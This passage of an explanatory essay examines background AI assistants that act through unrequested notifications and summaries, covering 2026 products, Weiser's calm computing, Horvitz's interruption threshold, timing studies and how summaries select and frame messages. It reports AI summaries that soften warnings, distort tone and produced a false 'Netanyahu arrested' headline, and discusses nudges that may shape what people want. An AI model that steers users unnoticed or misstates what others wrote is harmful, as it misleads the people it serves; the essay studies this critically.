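# Background AI Assistants That Influence People Through Notifications: How They Work and When Their Influence Is Ethical

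## What a background assistant is, and the idea of computing that goes unnoticed

A background assistant is an AI system that monitors a person's context (messages, calendar, location, screen contents) and acts mainly through reminders, summaries and suggestions that the person did not ask for at that moment. These appear on a lock screen or above a keyboard, without an apparent speaker. With a conversational assistant such as ChatGPT, a person opens it, types or speaks, and gets an answer in a recognisable voice. Both kinds of assistant may run on the same sort of language model.

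Suppose a phone shows the notification "You have a free hour. Rain starts at 21:00" at 19:40. Its owner, who had not planned to go out, reads it and goes for a walk. The notification is accurate and does not mention walking. To produce it, the background assistant had to read the owner's calendar, fetch a forecast, combine the two and choose 19:40 as the time to show the result.

Three features mark such a system. It acts unasked, it reaches people through notifications and summaries, and it has no character.

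"Unasked" means that the owner did not request a particular message at a particular time. Most of these products require their owner to turn on a setting once, and that permission then covers thousands of later messages. An alarm set for seven o'clock does not count as unasked, because the person chose both the message and its time. A storm warning sent to every phone in a county also falls outside the definition, because it does not draw on anyone's calendar or correspondence.

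The channel matters because a notification is short and mostly one-way. The recipient can tap it, swipe it away or ignore it, but usually cannot ask what prompted it. Character here means the stable name, voice and manner that make an assistant seem to be someone. A product name alone is not enough, since people talk about autocorrect without thinking of it as someone.

### Where the products of 2026 fall

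Samsung's Now Nudge, a feature of the Galaxy S26 phones, comes close to the pure form. Samsung's *How to use the Now nudge feature* (2026) describes software that recognises what is on the screen and places suggested actions above the keyboard. If a friend's message mentions a date and time, a button offers to save the appointment. If the message contains a location, a button opens it in a map. Other buttons offer to share photos, send money or write a reply. When a friend asks about the evening, according to Samsung's *Do More, Worry Less with the Galaxy S26 Series* (2026), the software also checks the calendar for conflicts, and the owner never has to open another app. The suggestion has no speaker. It sits where the thumb already is. (Samsung's marketing does drift towards a speaker, since it bills the phone as "Your AI Companion", but it gives Now Nudge no voice or personality to go with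 the phrase.)

A related feature, Now Brief, collects reminders and key information for the day. It can already remind someone of a seven o'clock dinner, show where the restaurant is and flag when to leave. It may later offer to book the ride too. In *One UI 9.5 could make booking an Uber part of your Now*, Android Authority reporter Hillary Keverenge (2026) describes signs in unreleased code that the phone would do this through Google's assistant Gemini. The code refers to Uber, Lyft, Kakao T and DiDi. Samsung may never ship this feature. Shaik (2026), in *Samsung is working on making Now Nudge more useful*, reports a similar extension to Now Nudge under the working name "Proactive Assistance". If either arrives, unrequested messages will go from stating facts about the evening to offering a purchase.

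Apple's notification summaries instead rework other people's words. Apple says the feature condenses long or stacked notifications, such as those from a busy group chat, so that the owner can scan them. A related setting, Reduce Interruptions, lets through only notifications that might need immediate attention. Apple's example is a text about an early pickup from daycare. Each summary appears under the name of the friend or newspaper that sent the original, so the sender seems to be speaking rather than the assistant, even though software generated the wording. Apple marks the change with italics. In a test version of iOS 26, 9to5Mac found that summaries from news apps also had the subtitle "Summarized by Apple Intelligence", added as a precaution after earlier summaries got headlines wrong. Summaries of friends' messages had the italics but no subtitle.

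Google's Dreambeans is an experimental app that works overnight, drawing on a user's Gmail, Calendar, Photos, YouTube and Search history to compose a short daily set of illustrated "stories". Google's June 2026 launch post, *Meet Dreambeans, an app that connects you with what matters*, gives the example of an employee whose inbox held a delivery confirmation for puppy treats and whose calendar held a visit from a friend. Without being asked, Dreambeans produced training tips for using the treats and a list of dog-friendly restaurants nearby. Google Labs' *Dreambeans* page, which now offers the app to all adults in the United States and India, describes one conversational element. A thumbs-down on a story opens a quick chat for feedback, which changes later stories but not the current ones.

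Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, both from September 2026, combine the conversational and background forms. Meta's *Introducing Muse* promises that talking to the agent "works just like messaging another person", and also that it will make suggestions "unprompted". Muse can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list, propose a menu for a dinner party, and take account of the guests' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations. It also keeps working after the user closes the app, and returns when something changes or it needs approval.

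Dots have more of a character. OpenAI draws them as colourful, fuzzy creatures that users can name (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). In *OpenAI's Dots*, an early review, Voorhees (2026) calls his Puck, after the sprite in *A Midsummer Night's Dream*. He writes about it by that name, and found its requests for access to more tools natural rather than annoying. But the selling point is what a Dot does unasked. In the Japanese version of its announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), OpenAI says a Dot's real value lies in finished work that arrives before the user has thought of asking for it. A heading on that page also describes Dots as the user's *bunshin*, roughly "other self", which is an odd description of a creature with its own name.

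These agents do much the same things in the background as the nameless products. According to Siegler (2026), in *Profoundly Proactive*, they monitor an inbox, a calendar and a to-do list and work out what to nudge their user about. Siegler, an investor and blogger who has tested both and likes them, thinks this initiative sets the new assistants apart from Alexa and the old Siri but could also make them fail, because people will switch off a service whose suggestions come too often or seem "creepy".

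In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a Dot detects that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar, and suggests two food deliveries with prices. In Samsung's leaked code, the phone would detect an upcoming dinner, check the time, and suggest a car. Both infer a need from a calendar and offer to spend the owner's money on it, and both leave the owner to confirm. They work alike even though only the Dot has a face and a name, so it seems better to apply the three features to single messages than to whole products. A Muse user who spends ten minutes planning a party in chat is using a conversational assistant. If the same user glances at a one-line reminder from Muse on a lock screen the next morning, the experience is much closer to Now Brief.

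### Two meanings of "transparent"

Designers and regulators both want such systems to be transparent, and they can mean nearly opposite things by it.

"Transparent" can mean *unnoticed*, as when people look through a thing without seeing it. Computer engineers have long used the word this way. In *The Computer for the 21st Century* (1991), Mark Weiser, who ran the computer science laboratory at Xerox PARC, a research centre in California, called "the transparent linking of wired and wireless networks" an unsolved problem. He meant connecting the networks so that users would never have to think about the connection. In *The World is Not a Desktop* (1993), he made the idea a general standard, writing that "a good tool is an invisible tool". His examples were eyeglasses, through which one looks at the world, and a blind man's cane, through which he feels the street.

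In the other sense, a transparent thing is *open to inspection*, meaning people can see how it works and what it has done. Meta promises Muse users this kind of transparency with "a complete audit trail" of the agent's past and planned actions, and OpenAI provides it in Dots through an Activity View, where users can watch and redirect ongoing work.

A tool can go unnoticed in use and still be open to inspection. People forget they are wearing eyeglasses, but they can take them off and find the scratch. The walk message is harder to classify. The owner notices the words, but not that software chose these two facts out of everything it could have shown, and chose this moment to show them. Weiser's description of writing as "literally visible, effectively invisible" fits the message rather well. An audit trail would only partly help, because a record of what an agent did does not by itself explain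 why one suggestion reached the screen and forty others did not.

Another difference limits how far Weiser's praise of invisible tools applies to background assistants. He held that tools become invisible in use, usually through practice. His own fingers knew the commands of the text editor vi long after he had consciously forgotten them. Similarly, someone who has learned to use a cane stops noticing it and feels the street through it. The phone's owner hasn't practised anything, and the assistant's selection of notifications is invisible only because nobody put it on display. What the owner receives is somebody else's inference about what would be worth knowing at 19:40.

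### Weiser against the butler

The idea that computing should go unnoticed is older than any of these products, and it began partly as an argument against assistants. Weiser's 1991 article opened by claiming that "the most profound technologies are those that disappear". His first example was writing, since people read a street sign as they pass without noticing that they are reading. His second was the electric motor. A factory in 1900 had one engine that drove dozens of machines through shafts and pulleys. By around 1990, the shop manual of a typical car listed twenty-two motors and twenty-five solenoids, none of which drivers think about. Weiser expected computers to become just as unnoticeable, with hundreds of them in a room, each the size of a sticky note, a sheet of paper or a blackboard. He called this ubiquitous computing.

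The rival idea was the interface agent, a program that acts as a personal helper. Its best-known champion was Nicholas Negroponte, the founding director of the MIT Media Lab, and its emblem was an English butler. *Does Ubiquitous Computing Need Interface Agents?* (Weiser, 1992), a set of slides from October of that year, quotes without attribution the ideal of a computer like a "well-trained, long-standing English butler" that knows its owner's habits, friends and goals intimately. Weiser later described arguing with Negroponte on a stage at the Media Lab before 700 people, while an actor dressed as a butler introduced the speakers and made snide remarks. The slides are very likely from the same event, since they list Negroponte among the morning's speakers. In *Open House*, Weiser (1996) called the butler "fun, up to a point, but also distracting and intrusive".

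Weiser had several objections to assistants. One was that an assistant with knowledge and a personality might require researchers to solve artificial intelligence first. This objection is much weaker now that language models read people's inboxes. Another was that an agent keeps the computer in the foreground, because talking to it, commanding it or having a relationship with it takes up the attention it was supposed to free. He called such an assistant "underfoot". He also doubted that people know what they want and that a clever servant need only fetch it. He thought people are opportunists who muddle through and never do exactly the same thing twice. This last objection still matters, and it raises a concern about notifications. If people's wants are partly unformed when a well-timed message arrives, the message may help to form a want as well as serve one.

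The talk's clearest example is an aircraft cockpit, where the aim is to help the pilot avoid a collision. An interface agent would act like a co-pilot, monitoring the situation and calling out "collision, collision, go right and down" when danger comes. Ubiquitous computing would instead give the pilot a simpler, better aeroplane, with a constant background display of the surrounding airspace. Weiser claimed that a pilot with that display would no more fly into another aircraft than a person would try to walk through a wall.

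Both designs use the same data. The voice gives the pilot an instruction to follow, while the display leaves the pilot to decide what to do. Weiser preferred the display, and it seems better for a pilot with time to look, since it also supports decisions that its designers didn't foresee. It is weaker when seconds count or when the pilot is busy with something else. The standard collision-avoidance system on airliners uses both, showing nearby traffic on a screen and speaking commands to climb or descend.

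The walk message falls between the two halves of the cockpit example, as does most of what background assistants produce. Unlike the voice, it gives no order. It presents two items once, at a moment that software selected, whereas a standing display would let the owner check the free hour, the rain and everything else at any time.

Weiser saw some of the difficulty himself. Near the end of the talk he listed possible problems with his own position, and the first was "A good butler is also invisible". He did not develop the point, but it is a large concession, because if the objection to a butler is his costume and chatter, it does not apply to a discreet one who lays out the umbrella and withdraws. He also conceded that an agent is the better model for "information filtering and controlling access to me", which is close to what Apple's summaries and its Reduce Interruptions setting do.

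Two of the contrasts Weiser drew between the approaches show that present products mix them. First, the agent keeps a "single locus of information about me", while ubiquitous computing spreads partial information over places, times and situations. Dreambeans, which can combine a person's mail, calendar, photographs and searches, is like the agent in this respect. Second, the agent's motto is "do what I mean", while the motto of ubiquitous computing is "when I want your help I'll ask for it". Every product described above, including the quiet ones, fails to meet the second motto. Background assistants have taken the absence of a personality from Weiser, but they know their owner and step in unasked, as the butler does.

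Weiser was not consistently opposed to unrequested messages, though. In the same talk he recommended an "anticipatory computer, that needs no commands". His 1991 article ends with a sketch of future life in which a woman named Sal stirs before she wakes. Her alarm clock senses her restless rolling and quietly asks "coffee?", and she mumbles "yes". The clock recognizes only two words, "yes" and "no", and has no personality. It is a background assistant by the definition above, and arguably the first in the literature to be described so exactly.

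Weiser and his PARC colleague John Seely Brown later called this ideal *calm technology*, meaning technology that informs people from the edge of their attention, moves to the centre when they need it, and then recedes. A traffic display in a cockpit can be calm in this sense, but a buzzing phone is a doubtful case because it starts at the centre. Samsung nonetheless uses similar language in its promotional copy, where Now Brief "quietly supports users" and Now Nudge helps them "stay in the flow". Flow was one of the words Weiser used for what technology should protect.

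Weiser's 1996 essay considers whether a computer that picks the tune that wakes its owner also sets the owner's mood for the day. A quick, urgent tune means an important meeting at eight, and quiet, reflective music means nothing is scheduled until noon. Weiser thought the machine does not set the mood, because the owner may know that the meeting will be easy, or that the morning is free only because a dreaded salary review fills the afternoon. The tune "offers a point of view, nothing more". This defence is reasonable for his example, in which the owner already knows the calendar and can correct the impression the music gives. It is weaker when the system holds information that the owner has not seen or has forgotten, because the owner then has nothing to check that impression against.

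### Nudges, choice architecture and autonomy

Behavioural economics later supplied a vocabulary for this kind of influence. *Choice architecture* is how options are laid out for the person choosing: their order, their wording, what happens if the person does nothing, and when the question comes up. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term in their 2008 book *Nudge*. They argued that some layout is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put some dish first in the line, and whatever comes first will tend to sell better.

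A *nudge* is a change to that layout that predictably alters what people choose, without removing any option or much changing what the options cost. Moving the fruit to eye level is a nudge, but taxing or banning cake is not. Samsung's feature uses the word in its everyday sense, a light prod, and not all of its suggestions would be nudges in the technical sense. For example, a button that saves an appointment the owner was about to save anyway spares some typing but doesn't change the owner's choice.

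*Autonomy* is a person's capacity to act on their own aims and reasons, which is different from how many options they have. Someone who locks their phone in a drawer for the evening has fewer options but may be more autonomous as a result. A person can also keep every option and still act on an aim that someone else planted. A nudge by definition leaves all the options in place, so their presence does not settle whether the nudge respects autonomy.

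On the evening of the walk, the owner could have watched television, washed up, rung a friend or gone out. The message didn't rule out any of these options or make them more expensive. It did give the owner a deadline, because rain at 21:00 made 19:40 a good time to leave, and it mentioned no competing facts, such as an unanswered letter from the bank. The same forecast at 20:30, with the free hour nearly over, would have encouraged the owner to stay in. A Dot called Puck could have conveyed the same two facts as a remark ("quick walk before the rain?"), which would have given the owner somebody to agree with or be annoyed by.

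The line was a nudge if this owner, or people like this owner, go out more often when such lines appear, which can't be determined from one evening. If a friend asked the next day whose idea the walk was, the owner would probably say it was their own, and they might be right.

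## How the assistant decides when to interrupt

The walk message appeared at 19:40, but the software could have shown it earlier, later or not at all. The software decides in several steps, nearly all of which happen before anything reaches the screen. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's MAI-UI Team, describes one such sequence. It presents an AI agent that operates phone and computer apps, along with a layer of software that starts work from incoming notifications, without waiting for an instruction.

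### From notification to task card

The team's main example begins late at night, when a notification tells the user that the airline has cancelled the next morning's flight.

The team chose notifications over continuous monitoring of the screen or microphone because they take little computing power to process, tend to arrive while the user can still act, and let the user grant access app by app. But each notification contains only information from the app that sent it, so the airline's notification leaves out the meeting that the flight was for.

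A parser takes the notifications in short batches, discards the irrelevant ones, and turns each of the others into a record of its source, time, urgency, the people and things involved, and the actions available. The software then attaches the record to an *affair*, the team's word for an ongoing matter such as a trip, a purchase or some family business. An affair can last for days and include events from several apps. The cancellation joins the affair for this trip, which is linked to the meeting, so the software infers that the person probably wants to be at the meeting and that a train might serve as well as another flight.

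The software uses the updated affair to infer likely next steps, missing information and conflicts with other plans, and gives each conclusion a confidence estimate. A task generator then judges whether stepping in now is worthwhile, based on the urgency, the stakes, the strength of the evidence and the effort it would save the user. It can propose the task immediately, put it on a passive to-do list, or drop it. Using the list affects how the user sees the task as well as when, since the list takes none of their attention until they open it.

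If the task goes ahead, the software does low-risk preparation before interrupting the user, such as looking up trains, comparing travel times and checking the refund. It then shows the user a card with the options it has worked out. It doesn't book anything, make payments or message other people until the user confirms.

The software uses two memories to adjust these decisions over time. *Profile memory* stores what matters to the person, including preferences, relationships and routines. *Feedback memory* stores how the person responds to proposals (approving, changing, rejecting, ignoring or completing them), and the software uses it to re-estimate how valuable later proposals are and when to make them. Keeping the two separate makes sense because a parent may care a great deal about a daughter's school and still not want to read about it during a meeting.

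The report's headline scores, such as 92.2% success on the team's own test with real phones, measure whether the agent completes tasks, not whether it proposes them at a good moment. The task generator requires "sufficient value" before it interrupts, but the description doesn't quantify this. *Time and Space* (2026), a design for the memory of personal agents, sends a reminder only if a matter is still open, its deadline is near, and the expected value of acting outweighs the disruption. It also leaves both value and disruption for others to specify. The paper notes that reminders based on relevance alone become a stream of notifications, while a reminder that waits for complete evidence never fires.

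### The intervention threshold

In 1999, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research set out a way to put numbers on the benefits and drawbacks of interrupting in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. His test case was LookOut, an add-on to the Outlook email program. When someone opened an email, a text classifier, initially trained on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something or look at their calendar next. LookOut then chose whether to step in.

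There are four possible outcomes, because the person either wants the help or does not, and the software either acts or stays silent. Give each outcome a value *u*, and let *p* be the probability that the person wants the help. The expected values of the two choices are then:

acting: *p* × *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(act, unwanted)

silence: *p* × *u*(silent, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(silent, unwanted)

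Only the differences between acting and silence matter. Let *B* be the gain from a needed interruption, which is *u*(act, wanted) minus *u*(silent, wanted). Let *C* be the cost of a needless one, which is *u*(silent, unwanted) minus *u*(act, unwanted). Acting is better when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*. Horvitz's instruction was to set the two expected values equal and solve for the probability, which gives the intervention threshold:

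*p*\* = *C* / (*C* + *B*)

Suppose the walk message has a benefit of 6 for an owner who wants it and a harm of 2 for an owner who doesn't. The threshold is 2 / (2 + 6), or 0.25, so the phone should show the message if the chance that the owner wants it is above 25%. The units are arbitrary, because multiplying both numbers by ten doesn't change the threshold.

This rule allows many unwanted messages. When the probability that a message is wanted is exactly 25%, three messages in four are unwanted, but the total harm only equals the total benefit, because three needless interruptions at 2 each cancel one useful interruption worth 6. Even if an owner complains that most of the phone's suggestions are useless, the system may be working as designed.

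The threshold moves with the situation. Horvitz noted that an unwanted interruption does more harm when a person is deep in another task. If the owner is concentrating and *C* rises from 2 to 18, the threshold goes up to 0.75. If the owner is in a hurry and missing the message would be worse, so that *B* rises to 18 while *C* stays at 2, it falls to 0.1. A larger screen lowers *C*, since an unwanted window covers less of what the person is looking at. (If the provider's own gain from each message counts towards *B*, the threshold also falls, though the owner's wants have not changed.)

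LookOut could also ask first. A needless question usually does less harm than a needless action, but asking also helps less than doing what the owner wants. Suppose asking is worth 5 when the owner wants the help and −1 otherwise. Silence is then best when the probability that the owner wants help is below about 17%, asking is best between 17% and 50%, and acting is best above 50%. The option to ask raises the threshold for acting from 25% to 50%.

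Horvitz's LookOut could present the question in an ordinary dialog box or through an animated character that spoke and listened for an answer. If nobody replied, the character made an apologetic gesture and vanished. Horvitz wanted it to have the sensibility of an "intuitive, courteous butler". Weiser had argued against the butler model a few years earlier, but Horvitz's version included a formula for when to interrupt.

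A less disruptive signal can partly replace asking the user a question. In *Jarvis* (2026), a speech agent for group discussions either spoke up at once or first raised a hand and waited for permission. Participants' ratings on the item "not intrusive" rose from 3.57 to 4.70 when the agent raised a hand. Participants always tried the hand-raising version second, so the increase may partly reflect their getting used to the agent.

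### Why waiting can beat a good guess

LookOut's users wanted to read an email before being offered help with it, and they wanted more time for longer emails, up to a point. Horvitz measured these reading times and used them to delay the offer.

*Proactive Service Agents*, a recent survey (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), generalises this point. It treats silence as an action with its own value, because software that stays silent now can observe more and still speak later. The assistant should therefore compare speaking now with the best that could come of waiting.

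Suppose there is a 40% chance that the owner wants the walk message. Showing it now has an expected value of 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, which is positive, so under the simple threshold the phone would show it. But suppose that in ten minutes the phone will be able to detect whether the owner has settled down to a film or is wandering about the kitchen. If waiting lowers the value of a wanted message from 6 to 5, and the phone then shows the message only if the owner wants it, waiting has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 = 2. The phone should therefore wait, even though 40% is well above the 25% threshold. The rain at 21:00 limits how many times it can delay.

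Tang and colleagues add two conditions. First, a threshold based on need alone is reliable only if other things stay equal. They often don't, because a badly written suggestion or a risky action can be worse than silence, however great the need. Second, permission must be treated separately from the weighing of benefits. If the user has not authorised a booking, the software should not make it, however large the estimated benefit.

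### Two lines of research and a missing outcome

Most later systems did not start from Horvitz's simple rule, according to Tao An's 2026 survey, *When Should the Agent Speak?* The survey organises work on always-on assistants, such as smart glasses and software copilots, around the same comparison of expected benefit with expected cost. It divides this work into five layers: the signals a system collects, its decision whether to step in, the action it takes, its memory, and the evaluation of the result.

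An describes two bodies of research that hardly cite each other. Between 1999 and 2017, researchers rigorously modelled the downsides of interrupting people, but had no assistant that could do much after it interrupted. The proactive agents of 2024 to 2026 can do a great deal, and their designers have rediscovered those downsides separately. Some penalize false alarms, while others account for mental load, social awkwardness or computing time, and no one has combined these factors.

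The separation is no longer complete. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theory of when AI systems should take initiative, builds directly on Horvitz's timing calculation. The system in *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) estimates both whether a person needs help and whether they would accept it before it prepares a response, since people sometimes refuse help they need. On a public test set, *PRISM* reduced false alarms by 22.78% compared with strong earlier systems.

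An's most important point is that open-ended assistants have no agreed measure of whether an interruption was worth it, and so no shared reward to train on. In mobile health, researchers can learn when to send a prompt by randomising its delivery (the micro-randomised trial) and measuring an outcome they have already validated, something the person does soon afterwards. Nobody has established such an outcome for an assistant that might mention anything from puppy treats to a cancelled flight. For that kind of assistant, the values of *B* and *C* in the rule are largely guesses.

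An's proposed benchmark explicitly penalizes interruptions. An tested its automated scoring on 131.5 hours of labelled material, and the scores separated the reference strategies from one another. That is a useful check on the benchmark, but it does not supply the missing outcome.

Other researchers have worked on making the tests more realistic. *ProAgentBench* (2026) uses more than 500 hours of real computer sessions, in which activity comes in bursts that synthetic data lacks. *FLUID* (2026) replaces fixed time limits with windows that open when help first becomes possible and close when it stops being useful. It gives partial credit within those windows. Both can measure how well a system's timing matches a standard, but they don't measure whether people were better off for the interruption.

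### What people say about timing

When researchers have no agreed outcome to measure, they can ask people whether a message came at a good time. In *When 2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) used a virtual-reality headset to put 41 people in the passenger seat of a simulated self-driving car. Each person experienced six kinds of event under two policies. Under the first, a recorded voice announced every event immediately. Under the second, the voice spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on the event and what the passenger was doing. Events announced under both policies used the same recording.

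Passengers gave ratings from 1 to 7. In each pair below, the left figure is for announcing everything and the right is for the selective policy.

| Event | Passenger's activity | Selective policy | Appropriate | Interrupting | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 4.66 → 4.46 | 3.68 → 1.49 | 4.71 → 2.39 |
| Work zone | Watching the road | Silent | 4.37 → 4.61 | 3.90 → 1.63 | 3.85 → 2.51 |
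| Emergency vehicle | Phone task with breaks | At once | 6.05 → 6.07 | 1.90 → 2.46 | 5.88 → 5.93 |
| Later arrival time | Phone task with breaks | Delayed | 4.17 → 5.20 | 4.02 → 2.56 | 3.98 → 4.22 |
| Blocked drop-off | Watching a video | Delayed | 4.05 → 5.00 | 4.34 → 2.51 | 5.10 → 4.78 |
| Mild slowdown | Watching a video | Silent | 3.68 → 5.20 | 4.39 → 2.20 | 3.56 → 2.44 |

Delaying messages worked best, because passengers found the late messages less interrupting and more appropriate, with no detectable loss of usefulness. Silence also made the ride feel less interrupted, but it reduced usefulness each time. Average trust in the car's decisions about when to speak was nearly the same under both policies, at 4.95 and 4.96.

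Both policies played the same recording for the emergency vehicle at the same moment, but passengers rated it as slightly more of an interruption under the selective policy. A voice may stand out more in a quiet car. If so, how disruptive a message is depends partly on how many others the system has sent, and evaluating each message separately leaves out this effect.

Hamid and colleagues fixed all six responses in the simulated car before recruiting anyone, so the study tested a sensible hand-written rule, not a system that works out the timing for itself. The passengers were aged 19 to 30, and sessions lasted about an hour.

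In *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) examine whether current AI models can find the right moment to interrupt on their own. They had 89 people hold typed conversations in small groups, planning trips or discussing research. Afterwards the participants wrote 384 factual messages that an assistant could usefully have contributed. Each person then marked the ideal place for a message in the conversation and the range of acceptable places, or said that it should not appear at all.

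The researchers gave 15 models the same messages and asked them to choose where in the conversation each should appear. When the models had the whole conversation, they chose a place that at least one participant considered ideal 57.8% of the time. When they received the conversation one turn at a time and had to commit to a place as it unfolded, that rate fell to 19.0%. Of these live placements, 46.4% came before any participant would have accepted them, and only 1.0% came too late. Showing the models the next five turns raised the rate only to 22.4%.

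The participants had judged with hindsight, so Wang and colleagues also asked outsiders to do the task live. The outsiders scored 23.7% and were also often early, so the task is hard for people too. The models' scores varied widely around their average. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash with extended reasoning, scored 32.8%, higher than the outsiders.

Messages may come too early partly because the model decides again at every turn whether to send one. The typical conversation had 52 turns, and participants on average placed messages about halfway through. Suppose a model has a 5% chance at each turn of wrongly judging that the moment has come. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one in the first 25 turns is 72%, and a single error is enough to send the message. A phone that checks its threshold all evening has many more chances to be wrong.

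The models' written reasoning suggests another cause. Of the justifications for speaking, 92.8% relied on the message's fit with the current point in the conversation, and only 0.14% considered whether a better moment might come later. This reasoning is an imperfect guide to what produces a model's answer, but it matches the errors. The models mostly checked whether a message was relevant, which leads to a stream of notifications.

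### Where the calculation breaks down

LookOut had to guess at only one narrow aim, but a background assistant with access to someone's calendar and correspondence has to guess among an open-ended set of aims. The threshold is only as good as the probability estimate it is used with. If the software estimates a 40% chance that the owner wants the walk message and the true figure is 10%, sending it appears to have an expected value of 1.2 but actually has an expected value of -1.2. The traveller with the cancelled flight may have been dreading the meeting, in which case a card listing trains is unwelcome however well it is written.

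A more basic problem is that Horvitz's calculation assumes the person either has the goal or doesn't before the software acts. Weiser's doubts about settled wants allow that the walk message itself produced the wish to go out. If it did, there was no fact at 19:39 that could make the probability right or wrong. A feedback memory would still count a tap on the message as approval, and so as evidence that the guess was correct.

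The right value of *C* also varies between people. In the car study, the more people had trusted automated vehicles beforehand, the more favourably they tended to judge the selective policy relative to constant announcements (a correlation of 0.79 for appropriateness). One passenger valued the "quiet periods when nothing required my attention", while another complained that the same silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event".

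An assistant can learn these differences, but it has to start interrupting before it has learned them, and early mistakes are the most likely to make people switch it off. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this problem by training an assistant on 1,000 simulated people and then adapting it to each real user. They sorted preferences into five kinds: when to step in, which areas of life to prioritise, how much to do without asking, how to phrase things, and how to adjust to different places. In a study with 34 participants, satisfaction, trust and comfort rose as the assistant adapted over several sessions. This is encouraging, though the assistant's initial assumptions about users still come from people simulated by a language model.

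The problems caused by an assistant's silence are the hardest to see. Google Labs recommends "treating silence as an explicit decision", which is good advice, but the software learns very little from that decision. Tang and colleagues point out that feedback is selective. An assistant records a rejection when it makes a poor suggestion, but when it stays silent, it usually cannot observe whether the person needed help. Training on acceptance therefore favours moments when people easily say yes and can miss the people who would have benefited most.

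This can become self-confirming. If the owner ignores every evening message during a bad week at work, the phone may raise its threshold for evenings. It then stays quiet after the bad week ends and collects no evidence that anything has changed. One remedy is to send an occasional message that the current estimate would rule out, deliberately interrupting the owner to find out whether they mind. Without some such test, a withheld message leaves no trace in the feedback memory, and the owner has no reason to suspect that they missed one.

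## How summaries select and frame what a person sees

A lock screen has room for only a line or two, so an assistant often has more to report than it can show. A summary that condenses five messages into one line can influence the phone's owner without recommending anything, because that line may be all they know when deciding whether to reply, hurry home or put the phone away.

### Four operations on five messages

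Suppose five messages about Saturday's dinner arrive in a group chat while the phone's owner is out. Priya has booked a table for 19:30. Tom may be ten minutes late because of the trains. Ana can come but has to leave by nine because she works early on Sunday. Priya adds that the set menu costs £45 a head and asks whether that suits everyone. Joe replies that he wanted somewhere cheaper but is happy to go along with the others. The phone condenses the messages to "Dinner booked Saturday 19:30; Joe wanted somewhere cheaper".

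The software produced that line by selecting two of the five messages, leaving out some of their detail, putting them in order and choosing the wording. Each row of the table changes one of these four operations and keeps the rest of the line the same.

| Operation | Change | Resulting line |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting | Ana's message replaces Joe's | Dinner booked Saturday 19:30; Ana has to leave by nine |
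| Leaving out detail | The rest of Joe's message goes back in | Dinner booked Saturday 19:30; Joe wanted somewhere cheaper but is happy to come |
| Ordering | The two items swap places | Joe wanted somewhere cheaper; dinner booked Saturday 19:30 |
| Wording | "Complained" replaces "wanted" | Dinner booked Saturday 19:30; Joe complained about the price |

An owner who reads about Joe may write to him to apologise or look for another restaurant, while one who reads about Ana may ask Priya to move the table to seven. With five messages and room for two, the software can select any of ten pairs, or twenty if the order counts, and it also chooses the wording.

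The phone left out the part of Joe's message where he agreed. Qualifications like this are easy to lose because the sentence still makes sense without them. Swapping the two items makes it seem that Joe objected and Priya went ahead anyway, although Joe wrote last. "Complained" makes a mild preference sound like a grievance, and Joe might dispute it. He could hardly dispute the other lines, because they are accurate.

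A considerate friend summarising the chat would have to perform the same four operations, so it is no objection to a summary that it leaves things out. What matters more is whether the software's choices follow a pattern over thousands of messages, and whether the owner would want that pattern. (Whether a misleading omission amounts to manipulation is a separate question.)

### What models tend to keep and change

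AI summaries can give a point too much weight because it is repeated. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that Amazon's AI summaries of customer reviews over-represent fake reviews for this reason. The summaries emphasise themes that many reviews share, and fake reviews produce more of these themes because they are more alike than genuine ones. A similar summary of the group chat would emphasise the price, which two people mentioned, over Ana's early shift.

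In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) measured how summaries change wording and emphasis. They had four language models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Another model labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the label changed in 21.86% of cases. They also split each original into thirds and compared the summary with each part. In 5.94% of cases the summary was markedly closer to the beginning than to the middle, which is a problem when a review opens with praise and gets to the fault later.

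Most of the changes in tone were small. For each model, at most 2.2% of summaries changed from negative to positive, and at most 2.2% from positive to negative. The models mostly shifted the tone toward neutral, most often from negative in the interviews and from positive in the reviews. All four models are now old, but one has 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), about as many as the model Apple runs on its phones.

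Even a small change in tone can matter when it softens a warning. *Soft Deception by Design*, a set of slides on AI summaries of hotel reviews, reports that the summaries were more positive than the reviews. The gap was largest for hotels with low ratings and for hotels with few reviews, where travellers most need a warning.

People also frame events when they summarize them, so it is useful to compare models' summaries with theirs. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compared framing in news summaries from 27 models and in summaries written by people. Pastorino and Moosavi define framing as selective emphasis and omission that shapes how readers interpret an event. The models' summaries often had higher rates of framing, particularly on science and public health. The rates also varied considerably with how developers had trained the model, which suggests that developers can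 reduce them.

### Apple's false headlines

Apple's notification summaries are the best-documented case of such software failing in public. Apple (2024) reports that a model of about 3 billion parameters runs on the phone, with a small add-on specifically for summaries. Apple trained the add-on using summaries that larger models wrote, after a filter removed the poor ones. People then graded 750 responses for each kind of summary on five dimensions. Apple rated a summary good only if it was good on all five, and poor if it was poor on any. It acknowledged that its summaries "occasionally remove important nuance".

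On 21 November 2024, the software condensed three New York Times alerts into one notification that began "Netanyahu arrested". The newspaper had reported that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. By leaving out the word "warrant", the summary described an arrest that had not happened.

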